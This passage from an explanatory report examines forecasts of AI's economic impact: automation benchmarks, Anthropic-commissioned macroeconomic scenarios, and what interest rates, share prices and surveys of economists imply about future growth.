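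Much of that increase does not come from better models. The calculation leaves out Acemoglu's profitable share, so it assumes that firms use AI for every exposed task. It also treats a 175 percent rise in output per hour as a 175 percent saving, which would make the cost of the work negative. Someone who gets 2.75 times as much done per hour saves 64 percent of the labour. Using that figure lowers the gain to 7 percent, and including the profitable share lowers it to 1.7 percent. Better models therefore raise Acemoglu's estimate to about two and a half times its original value, if his other inputs stay the same.

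### What AI agents can finish alone

The other inputs have changed from the values he used. In the 2023 studies, people did the work with help from AI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested whether AI agents could do whole freelance jobs by themselves. They bought samples of past work from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork and collected others elsewhere online. Each sample had the client's brief, the files needed and the finished product. The final set contains 240 projects in fields such as architecture, animation, product design and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200.

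An agent gets the brief and the files, and trained human judges compare its result with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects in which the judges find the agent's work at least as good. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the standard is work that a paying client would accept. Two judges looking at the same work agreed more than 94 percent of the time.

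The best agent scored 2.5 percent in October 2025 and 16.1 percent in July 2026 (Clark 2026, *Import AI 464*). In November 2026 the best score was 41.3 percent, according to results published with Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The same table lists 17.9 percent for Anthropic's previous Fable model and about 21 percent for two other leading models, so a single release nearly doubled the best score.

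That is a much bigger change than the 2024 papers allow for, and it affects more than one input. Suppose a client has a $200 project. Having an AI agent try it and paying someone to check the result carefully costs $50. If the agent fails, the client hires a freelancer.

| Chance that the agent succeeds | Average cost of the project | Saving |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2.5% (October 2025) | $245 | –23% |
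| 16.1% (July 2026) | $218 | –9% |
| 41.3% (November 2026) | $167 | 16% |

At these prices, trying the agent first lost money until its success rate passed 25 percent. A forecaster measuring the share of profitable projects would have excluded this kind in July and included it four months later. Mazeika and colleagues measure savings with what they call autoflation, the fall in the total cost of all the projects if each goes to the cheapest worker, human or AI, who can do it acceptably. This measure leaves out the cost of checking which AI results are acceptable, which is most of the $50 here.

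The index still can't replace the exposed share in the formula. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical work, projects that require talking to people, work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking, and some hard-to-evaluate kinds of programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the projects are well defined and largely self-contained, so a high score wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession. By the time a freelancer sees a brief, somebody has already decided what to make and collected the files, which is the hard part of many office jobs.

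Even so, an estimate of the share of tasks exposed to AI is clearly too low now if it is based on what language models could do in 2023. Few people rating tasks that year would have expected an AI system to finish an architect's or animator's project alone.

### Anthropic's three scenarios

Korinek and colleagues built their model to let people compare such assumptions. Its central equation is Acemoglu's formula with slightly different definitions. The 2026 values in the table are estimates from current data, and the 2030 values are assumptions.

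| Input | Mid-2026 | Modest, 2030 | Substantial, 2030 | Extreme, 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of all work that AI can affect | 14% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How much of that work people use AI for | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Share of all work done with AI (the product) | 1.4% | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain on work done with AI | 35–57% | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Part of the AI work that needs no person | – | 50% | 75% | 90% |
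| New human tasks for every 100 automated | – | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Two further inputs are how hard it is for displaced workers to change occupation and how quickly other employers advertise jobs. The model then simulates the economy month by month.

| Result at the start of 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| Output, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
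| Output growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of machines and other capital, compared with no AI | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Wages in cognitive occupations, compared with no AI | +0.4% | –0.3% | –11.5% |
| Wages in all other occupations, compared with no AI | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment among cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

The first row is the formula. In the modest scenario, AI raises TFP about as much in six years as Acemoglu expects in ten, and firms use it for nearly as much work as he ever expects them to. The approximation is surprisingly close even in the extreme scenario, where simple multiplication gives 14.4 percent and the exact solution gives 13.4 percent.

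Output rises more than twice as much as TFP because automated work needs machines, and the model assumes that investors supply them readily. Each 1 percent rise in the return on capital before depreciation increases the supply of capital by 3 percent. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge that this is more than five years of saving at historical rates would produce, but argue that companies can build data centres in a year or two and raise the money worldwide. If each 1 percent rise in the return increased the supply of capital by only 1 percent, output in the extreme scenario would be 21 percent above the no-AI path instead of 32 percent, and the average wage would be 9 percent below that path instead of 10 percent above it.

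The forecast that average wages rise therefore depends on a number nobody has measured for this kind of investment. The unemployment figure is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that half of any gap between the cognitive wage and the level at which everyone would be employed closes each year, and economists don't agree on this rate. In the extreme scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers would be 2.6 percent if wages adjusted at once, but their wages would be 42 percent lower than without AI. If wages adjusted much more slowly, unemployment would be 24 percent and their wages slightly higher than without AI.

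The 15 percent growth rate also applies only while firms in the model are moving work to AI at their fastest pace. AI can affect at most 62 percent of work, the share of American workers in management, professional, sales and office jobs, so the fastest growth would have to end as that work ran out.

### What the model leaves out

The model assumes that AI does no physical work and that robots don't improve. As a result, wages for electricians and cleaners rise by a third in the extreme scenario, since demand for their work grows and displaced office workers struggle to move into those jobs. Leaving out robots is reasonable for 2030, given how few robots factories make today, but it would not be for 2040. Korinek and colleagues say this is largely why their estimates stop at 2030. Robots may also improve quickly. Anthropic reports that its new Fable model scored 64.9 percent on a test with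 simulated robots, up from 27.6 percent for the previous one, though doing well in a simulation doesn't mean robots are ready for building sites.

In the model, AI also speeds up research very little. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI. One reason is that the model uses Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole economy, which implies a returns parameter of about a third. Another is that it lets research improve productivity in general but not AI itself, so Davidson's feedback loop can't appear in the results. Korinek and colleagues call their figure for this effect a likely lower bound. For readers persuaded by METR's evidence about Anthropic, faster AI progress would show up in the model's inputs instead, as a quicker rise in what AI can do.

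Korinek and colleagues say that none of the three scenarios can be ruled out, but they don't assign probabilities, so readers must choose their own to calculate an expected gain. With probabilities of 60 percent for the modest scenario, 30 percent for the substantial one and 10 percent for the extreme one, expected output in 2030 is 6.7 percent higher, and nearly half of that gain comes from the extreme scenario. Moving 10 percentage points from the modest scenario to the extreme one raises the expected gain to 9.8 percent. The average therefore depends mostly on the scenario with the least evidence.

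### What the public's answers add

Korinek and colleagues surveyed 10,980 American adults, and the results give some idea of which inputs people find believable. The survey covered eight tasks, ranging from writing routine emails to making a discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize. The median respondent expected AI to do six of them as well as a skilled professional by 2030, and people to use it for about 40 percent of what it could do. About 30 percent of respondents thought AI would save no time even on a task that suited it, while 49 percent thought it would at least halve the time.

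Only 3,259 people answered every question for 2030. The model turned each person's answers into a forecast of output, and the middle half of these forecasts ranged from 3 to 19 percent above the no-AI path. The median, 8.6 percent, is close to the substantial scenario.

That match depends on which question one uses. Respondents in cognitive jobs expected AI to manage 71 percent of the work represented by the task list, but only 27 percent of their own working hours. Their answer about their own jobs would put the share of all work that AI can affect at about 17 percent in 2030, below the modest scenario. People may underestimate how replaceable they are, but they also know their own jobs much better than they know what a bookkeeper or a scientist does, so it isn't obvious that the list gives the better answer.

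### Who published it

Anthropic sells the technology whose effects the paper estimates, and Korinek and colleagues used the company's model, Claude, as a research and writing assistant. They state that the views are their own. It is hard to say which result would suit the company, since a forecast of 15 percent growth may attract investors and a forecast of mass unemployment may attract regulators.

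The inputs are a better place to look for bias than the results. The estimate that AI could affect 14 percent of work in 2026 comes from records of what people use Claude for, as do the figures behind the share of AI work that needs no person. Claude's users may not be typical of all workers, although Korinek and colleagues say that the pattern matches broader surveys. Estimates from Claude conversations suggested that AI makes people about five times as productive on the tasks they bring to it. Using that figure would have been an easy way to exaggerate AI's effects, but the paper starts from gains of 35 to 57 percent, based on field trials and results at leading firms.

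### The labour market so far

The clearest signs of AI in employment statistics concern young people. In August 2026 the Stanford researchers Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported no widespread displacement, but found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. France's central bank reported in October that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations than in others since late 2022, but it found no discernible fall in total headcount.

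Neither finding proves that AI is responsible. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies, which employ many people in exposed occupations, cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic. The age pattern fits an AI effect fairly well, since beginners do much of the routine work that AI handles best, but beginners are also the first to lose out in an ordinary hiring freeze.

In the model of Korinek and colleagues, firms that need fewer people begin by not replacing those who leave. About 0.6 percent of cognitive workers leave their jobs each month in normal times, so a firm can shrink by 7 percent a year without dismissing anybody. In the substantial scenario, cognitive employment falls by 3.9 percent in three and a half years, which could happen without any dismissals. People looking for a first job would notice the decline long before people with jobs did. The model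 can't show this directly, because it doesn't distinguish new workers from experienced ones.

The muted effects so far fit all three of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, because the scenarios use the same estimates for mid-2026. In those estimates, AI does 1.4 percent of the economy's work and has raised TFP by about 0.3 percent, too little to stand out in national statistics.

The growth rates that Korinek and colleagues publish for each input imply that at the start of 2028 firms would use AI for about 2 percent of all work in the modest scenario, 4 percent in the substantial one and 7 percent in the extreme one. In the substantial scenario, the share would pass Acemoglu's 4.6 percent later that year, six years before his forecast ends.

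## What interest rates and share prices imply about future growth

People who buy long-term bonds and shares can lose money if they misjudge future growth, unlike the Americans whom Korinek and colleagues surveyed about 2030. These investors decide every day what to pay for money that will arrive in the 2040s or 2050s. If they expected the economy to be growing 30 percent a year by then, prices should already be different.

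### Why people who expect riches save less

The real interest rate is what a lender earns after inflation. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that it should rise sharply if investors expect transformative AI soon. Someone who earns $50,000 and expects her income to grow 30 percent a year along with the economy expects to earn about $690,000 in ten years. She has little reason to give up $1,000 now for slightly more than $1,000 then, and good reason to borrow. If most people reason this way, real rates have to rise until enough of them are willing to lend. Expecting AI to cause human extinction should also raise rates, because people save less if they don't expect to live to spend the money.

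Economists call the resulting formula the Ramsey rule:

real interest rate = impatience + curvature × expected growth

Impatience is the return people would want even if they expected no change in income. Curvature measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. To someone with twice the income, a dollar matters half as much at a curvature of 1 and a quarter as much at 2. With impatience at 1 percent and curvature at 1, expected growth of 2 percent gives a real rate of 3 percent, and expected growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent. Fear of extinction adds to impatience, so a 5 percent yearly chance of it raises the rate by about 5 points.

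This example assumes that investors are certain. Suppose instead that they expect 2 percent growth for ten years, followed by some chance of 30 percent growth for the next twenty. The same assumptions then give these rates on a 30-year bond:

| Chance of explosive growth from year 10 | 30-year real rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.35% |
| 25% | 4.0% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 10.6% |
| 100% | 21.7% |

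After two decades of 30 percent annual growth, a dollar would matter so little to bondholders that a bond's payout would be nearly worthless to them. A 10 percent chance of that future therefore cuts the price of a thirty-year bond by about 10 percent, which raises its yield by about a third of a percentage point. A 10 percent chance of extinction has almost the same effect.

Low real rates are therefore good evidence that investors aren't nearly certain of explosive growth. They don't reliably show whether investors give it a 2 percent or a 10 percent chance, because rates often move by a third of a point for other reasons. In the forum post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues concluded only that markets did not expect a "high probability" of either outcome, and the table supports that conclusion.

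### How closely rates have followed growth forecasts

Chow and colleagues tested the rule on professional forecasters' ten-year predictions for 89 countries. They measured real rates from inflation-linked bonds, whose payments rise with consumer prices, and from the yields on ordinary bonds minus forecast inflation. When forecasters raised their growth predictions, real rates tended to rise too. On average, one extra percentage point of expected growth went with a real rate about half a point higher, with estimates ranging from 0.2 to 1 point.

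Growth forecasts and interest rates are related, but only weakly. Changes in the forecasts accounted for between 1 and 10 percent of the variation in rate changes. The November 2023 draft also did not complete its planned test of cause and effect, which was to use announcements of new patents. The evidence on mortality is more direct. When a new AIDS treatment in Malawi lengthened people's lives, they saved more and spent more on schooling.

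The growth data cover a narrow range. To reduce noise, Chow and colleagues excluded cases in which expected growth changed by more than half a percentage point between consecutive surveys, though the relationship had the same direction when they included them. The AI forecast involves a 28-point rise in growth. At the measured slope, that would raise the real interest rate from 3 percent to about 18 percent, instead of the 31 percent a one-for-one response would give, but either increase would be obvious.

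The curvature parameter is a bigger problem. Economists usually set it between 0.5 and 5, which gives a real rate of 16 to 151 percent at 30 percent growth. One estimate, based on the choices of mortgage borrowers, puts it at 10. But those borrowers were choosing between budgets close to their current ones, and nobody has measured how much people value another dollar once they are fourteen times richer.

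Chow and colleagues discuss two cases in which people who expect to be richer might still want extra money nearly as much as before. People might care mainly about their income relative to their neighbours'. Or AI might bring new things worth buying, a possibility Philip Trammell has modelled. For example, if rich people in 2045 can pay for an extra decade of healthy life, saving for 2045 makes sense however fast the economy grows. Expected growth would then not raise interest rates, though a risk of extinction still would.

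### Rates in late 2026

When Chow and colleagues first published the argument, the American ten-year real rate was 1.6 percent, and Britain had recently sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond at minus 2.4 percent. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for 30 to 50 years or markets were badly wrong. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) took the first view and called a one-year real rate of 1.2 percent "utterly at odds" with such AI arriving within 20 years. A one-year rate covers only the next year, so it is not evidence about the 2040s. The paper also cited the 30-year rate, then 1.6 percent, which is more relevant because it covers that decade.

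That rate has since doubled. On 23 November 2026 it was 3.19 percent and the ten-year rate was 2.78 percent, according to *US-Anleihen* (2026), a German market report. Four days earlier the US Treasury had sold ten-year inflation-linked bonds at 2.903 percent, the highest rate at such an auction since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). By 6 December the ten-year rate was 2.95 percent (Lange, *10-Year TIPS Now Yield 2.95% Above Inflation*, 2026).

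If AI caused the whole rise of 1.6 percentage points in the 30-year rate since May 2023, then by the arithmetic behind the table, investors would now see roughly a 38 percent chance of explosive growth or extinction well before those bonds mature. Anyone who read the low rates of 2023 as evidence against such a future now has reason to be slightly less confident.

But there are more ordinary explanations. American consumer prices rose 3.8 percent in the year to October, and investors expected the central bank to raise rates in December. Tipswatch's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026) attributes most of this year's rise in yields to an inflation shock. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (March 2026), Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't showing up in interest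 rates.

An investor who decided in 2023 that markets were wrong and bet against long inflation-linked bonds would have made money since then, whether or not AI contributed to the gain.

### Bond prices around AI releases

To separate the effect of AI news from other influences on interest rates, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, updated July 2026) studied American bonds around 30 release dates of major models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Long-term rates fell, by more than a tenth of a percentage point for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks.

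To see whether this was luck, they repeated the analysis with 5,000 sets of random dates. After allowing for the number of bonds they checked, chance would produce movements this large about 4 percent of the time within three weeks either side of a release, and 13 percent of the time within six weeks. The falls were much larger around the 17 releases after which the forecast date for general AI moved closer on Metaculus, a site where volunteers forecast future events, than around the other 13.

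Good news about AI seems to lower real rates, whereas the simple rule implies that it should raise them. The rule probably leaves something out. With a curvature of 2, it would mean that each release cut investors' expectations of consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year. Thirty releases would add up to about 1.5 points, which is most of the growth that rich countries normally have. It is hard to believe that investors became that pessimistic while financing a record build-out of data centres.

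Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, also found that rates fell around AI releases, using a different measure. They estimated the natural rate, which is the real interest rate that would hold once temporary shocks had passed. It has risen about one percentage point since 2020. In three-day windows around 26 AI releases, their four estimates fell by a total of 0.23 to 0.35 percentage points. News about government budgets explained around a fifth of the rise, and they call the rest a puzzle. They took their list of releases from Andrews and Farboodi, so their study is more a check on the measurement than a second sample.

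### Who gets the gains

The Ramsey rule treats everyone as one person whose income grows with the economy, but the people most eager to save do the most to hold interest rates down. For example, AI could make its owners rich while office workers expect their incomes to fall 3 percent a year. With impatience at 1 percent and utility curvature at 1, those workers would accept an interest rate of minus 2 percent on their savings to have something to live on later.

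Two models by Caleb Maresca, an economist at New York University, give opposite results for how transformative AI would affect interest rates. In the later one, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to nearly zero, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In the earlier one, *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (2025), people who own more wealth when AI arrives get a larger share of its labour, and competition for wealth pushes one-year rates to between 10 and 16 percent, against about 3 percent without it. Both models describe AI that takes over most human work, so whether rates rise or fall depends on who ends up owning what.

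Faster growth can also lower yields on American government debt, because it brings in more tax and so makes the debt safer. The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI* estimates that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth would raise the value of that debt by $1.3 trillion and, if markets priced it in fully, lower ordinary ten-year yields by about 0.7 percentage points.

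Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) finds that interest rates fell around releases of closed models, which stay on their developers' computers, and rose around releases of open models, which anyone can download. This fits the unequal-gains account fairly well, since open models spread the benefits more widely. It fits the tax account less well, unless investors think open models produce less taxable profit.

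Together, these results greatly weaken the case for using interest rates to forecast growth. They weaken the argument about extinction less, because nobody, rich or poor, gains by saving for a year they won't live to see. But an investor who foresees extinction can profit only if other investors come to expect it before it happens, so prices might reflect that belief poorly too.

### Why share prices are harder to read

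Chow and colleagues explain why shares are worse evidence about future growth than bonds are. Extinction would make every share worthless. Even in a good outcome, governments might take the profits, or the public might not be able to buy shares in the winning company.

Faster growth can also lower share prices. A share's price is roughly its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the return investors want and the rate at which dividends grow. How growth affects that gap depends on the curvature of investors' utility, or how quickly extra consumption loses value to them as they get richer. At a curvature of 1, faster growth raises the return and the dividend growth rate equally, so the price stays the same. At a curvature of 2, a rise in growth from 2 to 10 percent widens the gap from 3 percentage points to 11, and the price falls from 33 times the dividend to 9. At a curvature below 1,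 faster growth raises the price.

### From data centres to a growth forecast

Wachter and Wachter (2026), in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, start with company investment. Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle invested $155 billion in 2022 and planned to invest about $755 billion in 2026. Wachter and Wachter estimate $1,090 billion for 2027, though no company had published a figure for that year.

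Wachter and Wachter assume that these companies aren't wasting their money. If a quarter of the equipment wears out every year, spending $155 billion a year just maintains a stock worth $620 billion. Spending from 2024 to 2027 comes to $2,452 billion, enough to replace what wears out and expand that stock to about 2.7 times its size. In their model, companies want 2.7 times as much equipment when their technology is 2.7 times as productive, so Wachter and Wachter infer a productivity boom of that size. They then suppose that another boom of the same size has a 50 percent chance of arriving in 2029, and again in 2030.

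| Scenario | Further booms | Probability | AI's share of output | Extra output by 2030 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 8% | 5% |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 19% | 20% |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 39% | 58% |

Wachter and Wachter's introduction gives about 40 percent for the singularity scenario, but their abstract and results give 58. The average across the scenarios is 26 percent extra output, and more than half of that comes from the last row. They set the probability at each of the forecast's two steps to 50 percent because that represents maximum uncertainty, and did not derive it from investment data or share prices.

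The size of the first boom has better support, but it reflects what managers believe, which can be wrong. Wachter and Wachter point out that telecoms companies in the late 1990s laid far more fibre-optic cable than customers wanted. Each of the five companies may also be building for a market that only one or two can win. Calculated separately, the factor is 2.0 for Amazon and 6.1 for Oracle, which looks more like a difference in ambition than in technology.

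### The 4 percent chance

Wachter and Wachter use share prices to infer the growth investors expect after 2030. In May 2026 the dividend yield on the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, was 1.06 percent. They add 5 points, for the extra return investors want for holding shares, to the 30-year real rate of 2.7 percent, which gives a required return of about 8 percent. Investors who want 8 percent and receive 1 percent in dividends must expect dividends to grow about 7 percent a year. A boom multiplies productivity by 2.7, a gain of 169 percent, so a 4 percent chance of a boom each year would produce that growth on average.

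The result depends heavily on what else could account for the 7 percent. The inputs in the table change one at a time, and each change carries over to the next step.

| Change to the inputs | Implied yearly chance of a boom |
| --- | --- |
| As in the paper, without rounding | 3.9% |
| Companies return as much again by buying back shares | 3.3% |
| Dividends would grow 2% a year without AI | 2.1% |
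| Investors want 3 extra points for holding shares, not 5 | 0.9% |

One correction goes the other way, because the paper treats the whole market as if it grew like the AI sector. If only half of the market's profits depended on AI, booms would have to come about twice as often to produce the same growth. Share prices can therefore fairly be read as implying anything from below 1 percent a year to perhaps 8 percent.

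The same method would have given a bad answer in January 2000, when the ten-year real rate reached a record 4.41 percent and the dividend yield was about 1.2 percent. From those figures, it gives a yearly chance of nearly 5 percent. Over the next three years, American share prices fell by almost half.

Even if the 4 percent annual chance of a boom is right, it would barely affect bond yields. Wachter and Wachter model a case in which AI makes up the whole economy and booms keep arriving at that rate. Expected growth rises by about 3.7 percentage points a year, and under the simple Ramsey rule the real interest rate would rise by as much. In their model, with moderate risk aversion, the real rate rises by only half a point, because nobody knows when a boom will come and people save in case it doesn't. In their simulations, 44 percent of the paths from 2030 to 2050 contain no boom.

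*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes how a spell of optimism could also produce high share prices, heavy investment and rising real rates, even if it isn't based on a sound forecast. If the optimism lasts until companies have installed enough equipment, the economy stays richer even after share prices fall, but if investors lose confidence earlier, the economy returns to where it started.

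## Surveys of economists, forecasters and digital-minds researchers

Interest rates and share prices reflect what investors expect but not why, so researchers have to ask people for their reasons. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and others to forecast the American economy in 2030 and 2050 and to explain their answers in writing. The questionnaire took about eight hours on average, and experts earned $100 an hour.

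### Who answered, and about what

| Group | People | Where the researchers looked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 69 | Authors on AI, growth or technology, conference speakers, leading economics departments |
| AI industry professionals | 27 | Companies with leading models or a lot of funding |
| AI policy professionals | 25 | American think tanks and research institutions |
| Superforecasters | 38 | People with a record of unusually accurate predictions, mostly from a tournament run by a US intelligence agency |
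| General public | 401 | An online panel |

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 experts, of whom 147 (3 percent) finished, and 121 of those met the criteria for their group. The economists who answered were younger and more often European than those invited. The researchers gave extra weight to underrepresented kinds of economist, which made little difference to the main results. But weighting by age or continent can't correct for interest in the subject, and people willing to spend eight hours on AI forecasts probably take AI more seriously than those who ignored the invitation.

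Respondents gave the odds that each of three descriptions would best match AI at the end of 2030.

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research | Writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student | Runs laboratories that make rapid advances in solar cells | Does years of research in months or days |
| Freelance software | Can do half of one-day jobs | Can do almost all five-day jobs | Beats every freelancer |
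| Robots | Can unload a dishwasher in some homes | Wash dishes as fast as people | Can help in any home or factory |
| Other | Tops up an online grocery order | Robotaxis can drive anywhere people can | Writes a prize-worthy book and negotiates the contract |

AI counted as having an ability only if it could use it as cheaply and reliably as people do. The descriptions covered only what AI could do, so respondents had to judge for themselves how quickly firms would use it.

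Economists on average gave the slow scenario a probability of 39 percent, the moderate one 47 percent and the rapid one 14 percent. Superforecasters were a little more sceptical, giving 45 percent to slow and 13 percent to rapid, while the public gave 18 percent to rapid. Some individual opinions were very different from these averages. Bayesian Investor, who took part as a superforecaster, reports in *FRI's Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) giving 3 percent to slow, 48 percent to moderate and 49 percent to rapid. That was the group's highest probability for rapid progress, and it raised the superforecasters' average by about a percentage point.

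### Much better AI, slightly faster growth

The table gives each group's median forecast for average yearly growth in total output over five years. "AI experts" combines the industry and policy groups.

| Group | 2025–2029 | 2025–2029 if AI progress is rapid | 2045–2049 | 2045–2049 if AI progress is rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
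| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

Economists therefore expect AI to improve a great deal but economic growth to change little. Their median forecast for growth up to 2030 was 2.0 percent if AI progress is slow, 2.6 percent if it is moderate and 3.3 percent if it is rapid. Weighting these by the odds of each scenario gives 2.5 percent, which matches their overall forecast. That is higher than eight of the nine government and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with, most of which were close to 2 percent.

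Labour-force participation, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, was 62.6 percent in early 2025. Economists expect it to fall to 58.3 percent by 2050, or to 55 percent if AI progress is rapid. In the rapid case, they also expect workers' share of income to fall from about 55 to 45 percent and output per hour to be growing 4 percent a year by 2050. Output per hour would grow faster than output itself because fewer people would be working.

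These figures imply an economy in which AI still replaces only a small part of human work. Suppose growth is 3.5 percent a year for twenty years instead of 2 percent. The weak-links formula then implies that AI makes about 14 percent of tasks free if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, or 18 percent if it is 0.3. Yet in the rapid description, AI outperforms people at most tasks by 2030. So either the economists expect firms to leave most of that ability unused for decades, or they expect using it to stay expensive. Some may not have believed the description when they answered.

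Karger and colleagues estimate that rapid AI progress would remove about 10 million people from the labour force by 2050. They subtracted the participation rate forecast under rapid progress, 55.0 percent, from the rate forecast under slow progress, 59.2 percent, and applied the difference to today's adult population. But that difference may reflect more than the effect of AI. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives the example of elections, where a forecast of the economy if one party wins doesn't show what its victory would cause. Similarly, a world with rapid AI progress has probably avoided a war over chip supplies, and avoiding that war would also have made its economy grow faster. Karger and colleagues accept that their subtraction doesn't cleanly isolate AI's effect.

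### The history behind the answers

Economists who expected modest growth most often argued that new technologies take time to raise productivity, as electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to do so. Others cited an ageing population, falling immigration and trade wars, or the years it takes to build power plants and data centres. According to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of its own survey, several also doubted that a developed country could sustain double-digit growth, because none ever has.

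Good evidence supports the argument from delay, and American firms' low rates of AI adoption so far fit it. But the delays with earlier technologies came partly from having to rebuild factories and retrain workers. An AI system that can reorganise an office's records and write its own instructions removes some of that work, though firms still need permits and managers who agree to the change. The precedents are therefore a reasonable guide to the next few years but a weaker one to 2050.

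The argument from precedent is weaker still. Nobody in 1800 had seen a country sustain 2 percent growth per person either.

Some economists also expected output to suffer if rapid AI led large numbers of people to leave the workforce. This assumes that output would still depend on workers as it does now, but rapid AI would be most likely to change exactly that. If machines can do the workers' jobs, people might leave precisely because production no longer depends on them.

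The respondents saw charts of past growth next to the questions, and Karger and colleagues concede that this may have drawn the answers towards the historical average, an effect psychologists call anchoring. The economists' forecasts for the rapid case are indeed close to past American figures. Growth last averaged more than 3.5 percent over a decade in 1992–2001. The economists forecast that the richest tenth of households will own 80 percent of the country's wealth in 2050, a share they last held in 1939.

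The fifth of respondents with the highest growth forecasts gave different reasons, mainly scientific breakthroughs that would outweigh any shortage of workers. A few thought American GDP might no longer be a meaningful measure, for instance if much of the economy moved into space.

### Splitting up the disagreement

Economists whose growth forecasts differ may disagree about how good AI will become or about what good AI does to an economy. Karger and colleagues measured which matters more by splitting up the variance of the forecasts. Variance is the average squared distance of the possible outcomes from their mean, so it grows with each forecaster's uncertainty as well as with disagreement between forecasters.

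They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. Forecaster A gives rapid AI a 40 percent chance, and expects growth of 8 percent if it comes and 2 percent if it doesn't. Forecaster B gives it 10 percent, and expects 6 percent growth with it and 2.4 percent without. Each also has a margin of error around these figures.

The calculation starts by pooling their beliefs, which gives an average chance of rapid AI of 25 percent. Pooled expected growth with rapid AI is 7.6 percent, much closer to A's figure because A thinks rapid AI is four times as likely. Expected growth without it is 2.24 percent. The gap between those two growth rates, together with uncertainty over which will apply, accounts for 89 percent of the variance. The other 11 percent comes from differences that would remain even if everyone knew how good AI had become. The final step divides each part into each forecaster's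 own uncertainty and differences between forecasters.

| Source of variance | Invented example | Economists, growth to 2030 | Economists, growth around 2050 | Economists, participation in 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasters doubt their own view of what a given level of AI does | 8% | 79% | 75% | 57% |
| Forecasters disagree about what a given level of AI does | 3% | 16% | 19% | 40% |
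| Forecasters doubt their own view of how fast AI will improve | 78% | 5% | 5% | 4% |
| Forecasters disagree about how fast AI will improve | 11% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Among the economists surveyed, disagreement about AI's effects on growth to 2030 is about fifty times as large as disagreement about the pace of AI progress. Both are small compared with each economist's own uncertainty. If AI progresses rapidly, the median economist's 80 percent range for growth around 2050 runs from 1 to 7 percent.

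Economists' disagreement about the pace of AI progress has so little effect on their growth forecasts partly because they expect rapid AI to add little to growth. The middle half of them gave rapid AI a 7 to 20 percent chance. If rapid AI adds about one percentage point to growth, moving from one end of that range to the other changes the growth forecast by 0.13 points. If they expected it to add 15 points, the same move would change the forecast by about 2 points.

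The researchers also had to merge the slow and moderate cases, because they hadn't asked for a range of outcomes in each. Economists disagreed most about how likely the slow case was, with the middle half giving it a probability between 17 and 60 percent, and after the merger this is wrongly counted as disagreement about effects. But they expected only 0.6 percentage points more growth in the moderate case than in the slow one, so the error can explain only about a tenth of the second row for 2030.

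### Models against people

Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 published forecasts of how much AI will add to annual growth. The lowest is 0.07 percentage points (Acemoglu), and the two highest are 18 (Korinek and Suh) and 30 (Epoch AI). The other 11 range from 0.1 to 2.8. He concludes that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics."

That is a fair description of his list. Putting Korinek and Suh's assumption of full automation into Acemoglu's framework would also produce a far larger estimate, so much of the gap between their results comes from the assumptions they chose about AI.

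Karger and colleagues asked all their respondents about the same AI. They also asked what people believed, which can differ a lot from what their models produce. Ege Erdil, lead author of Epoch AI's model, said he did not personally expect 30 percent growth over the next ten years. Cunningham's account of published models and Karger and colleagues' account of economists' beliefs may therefore both be correct.

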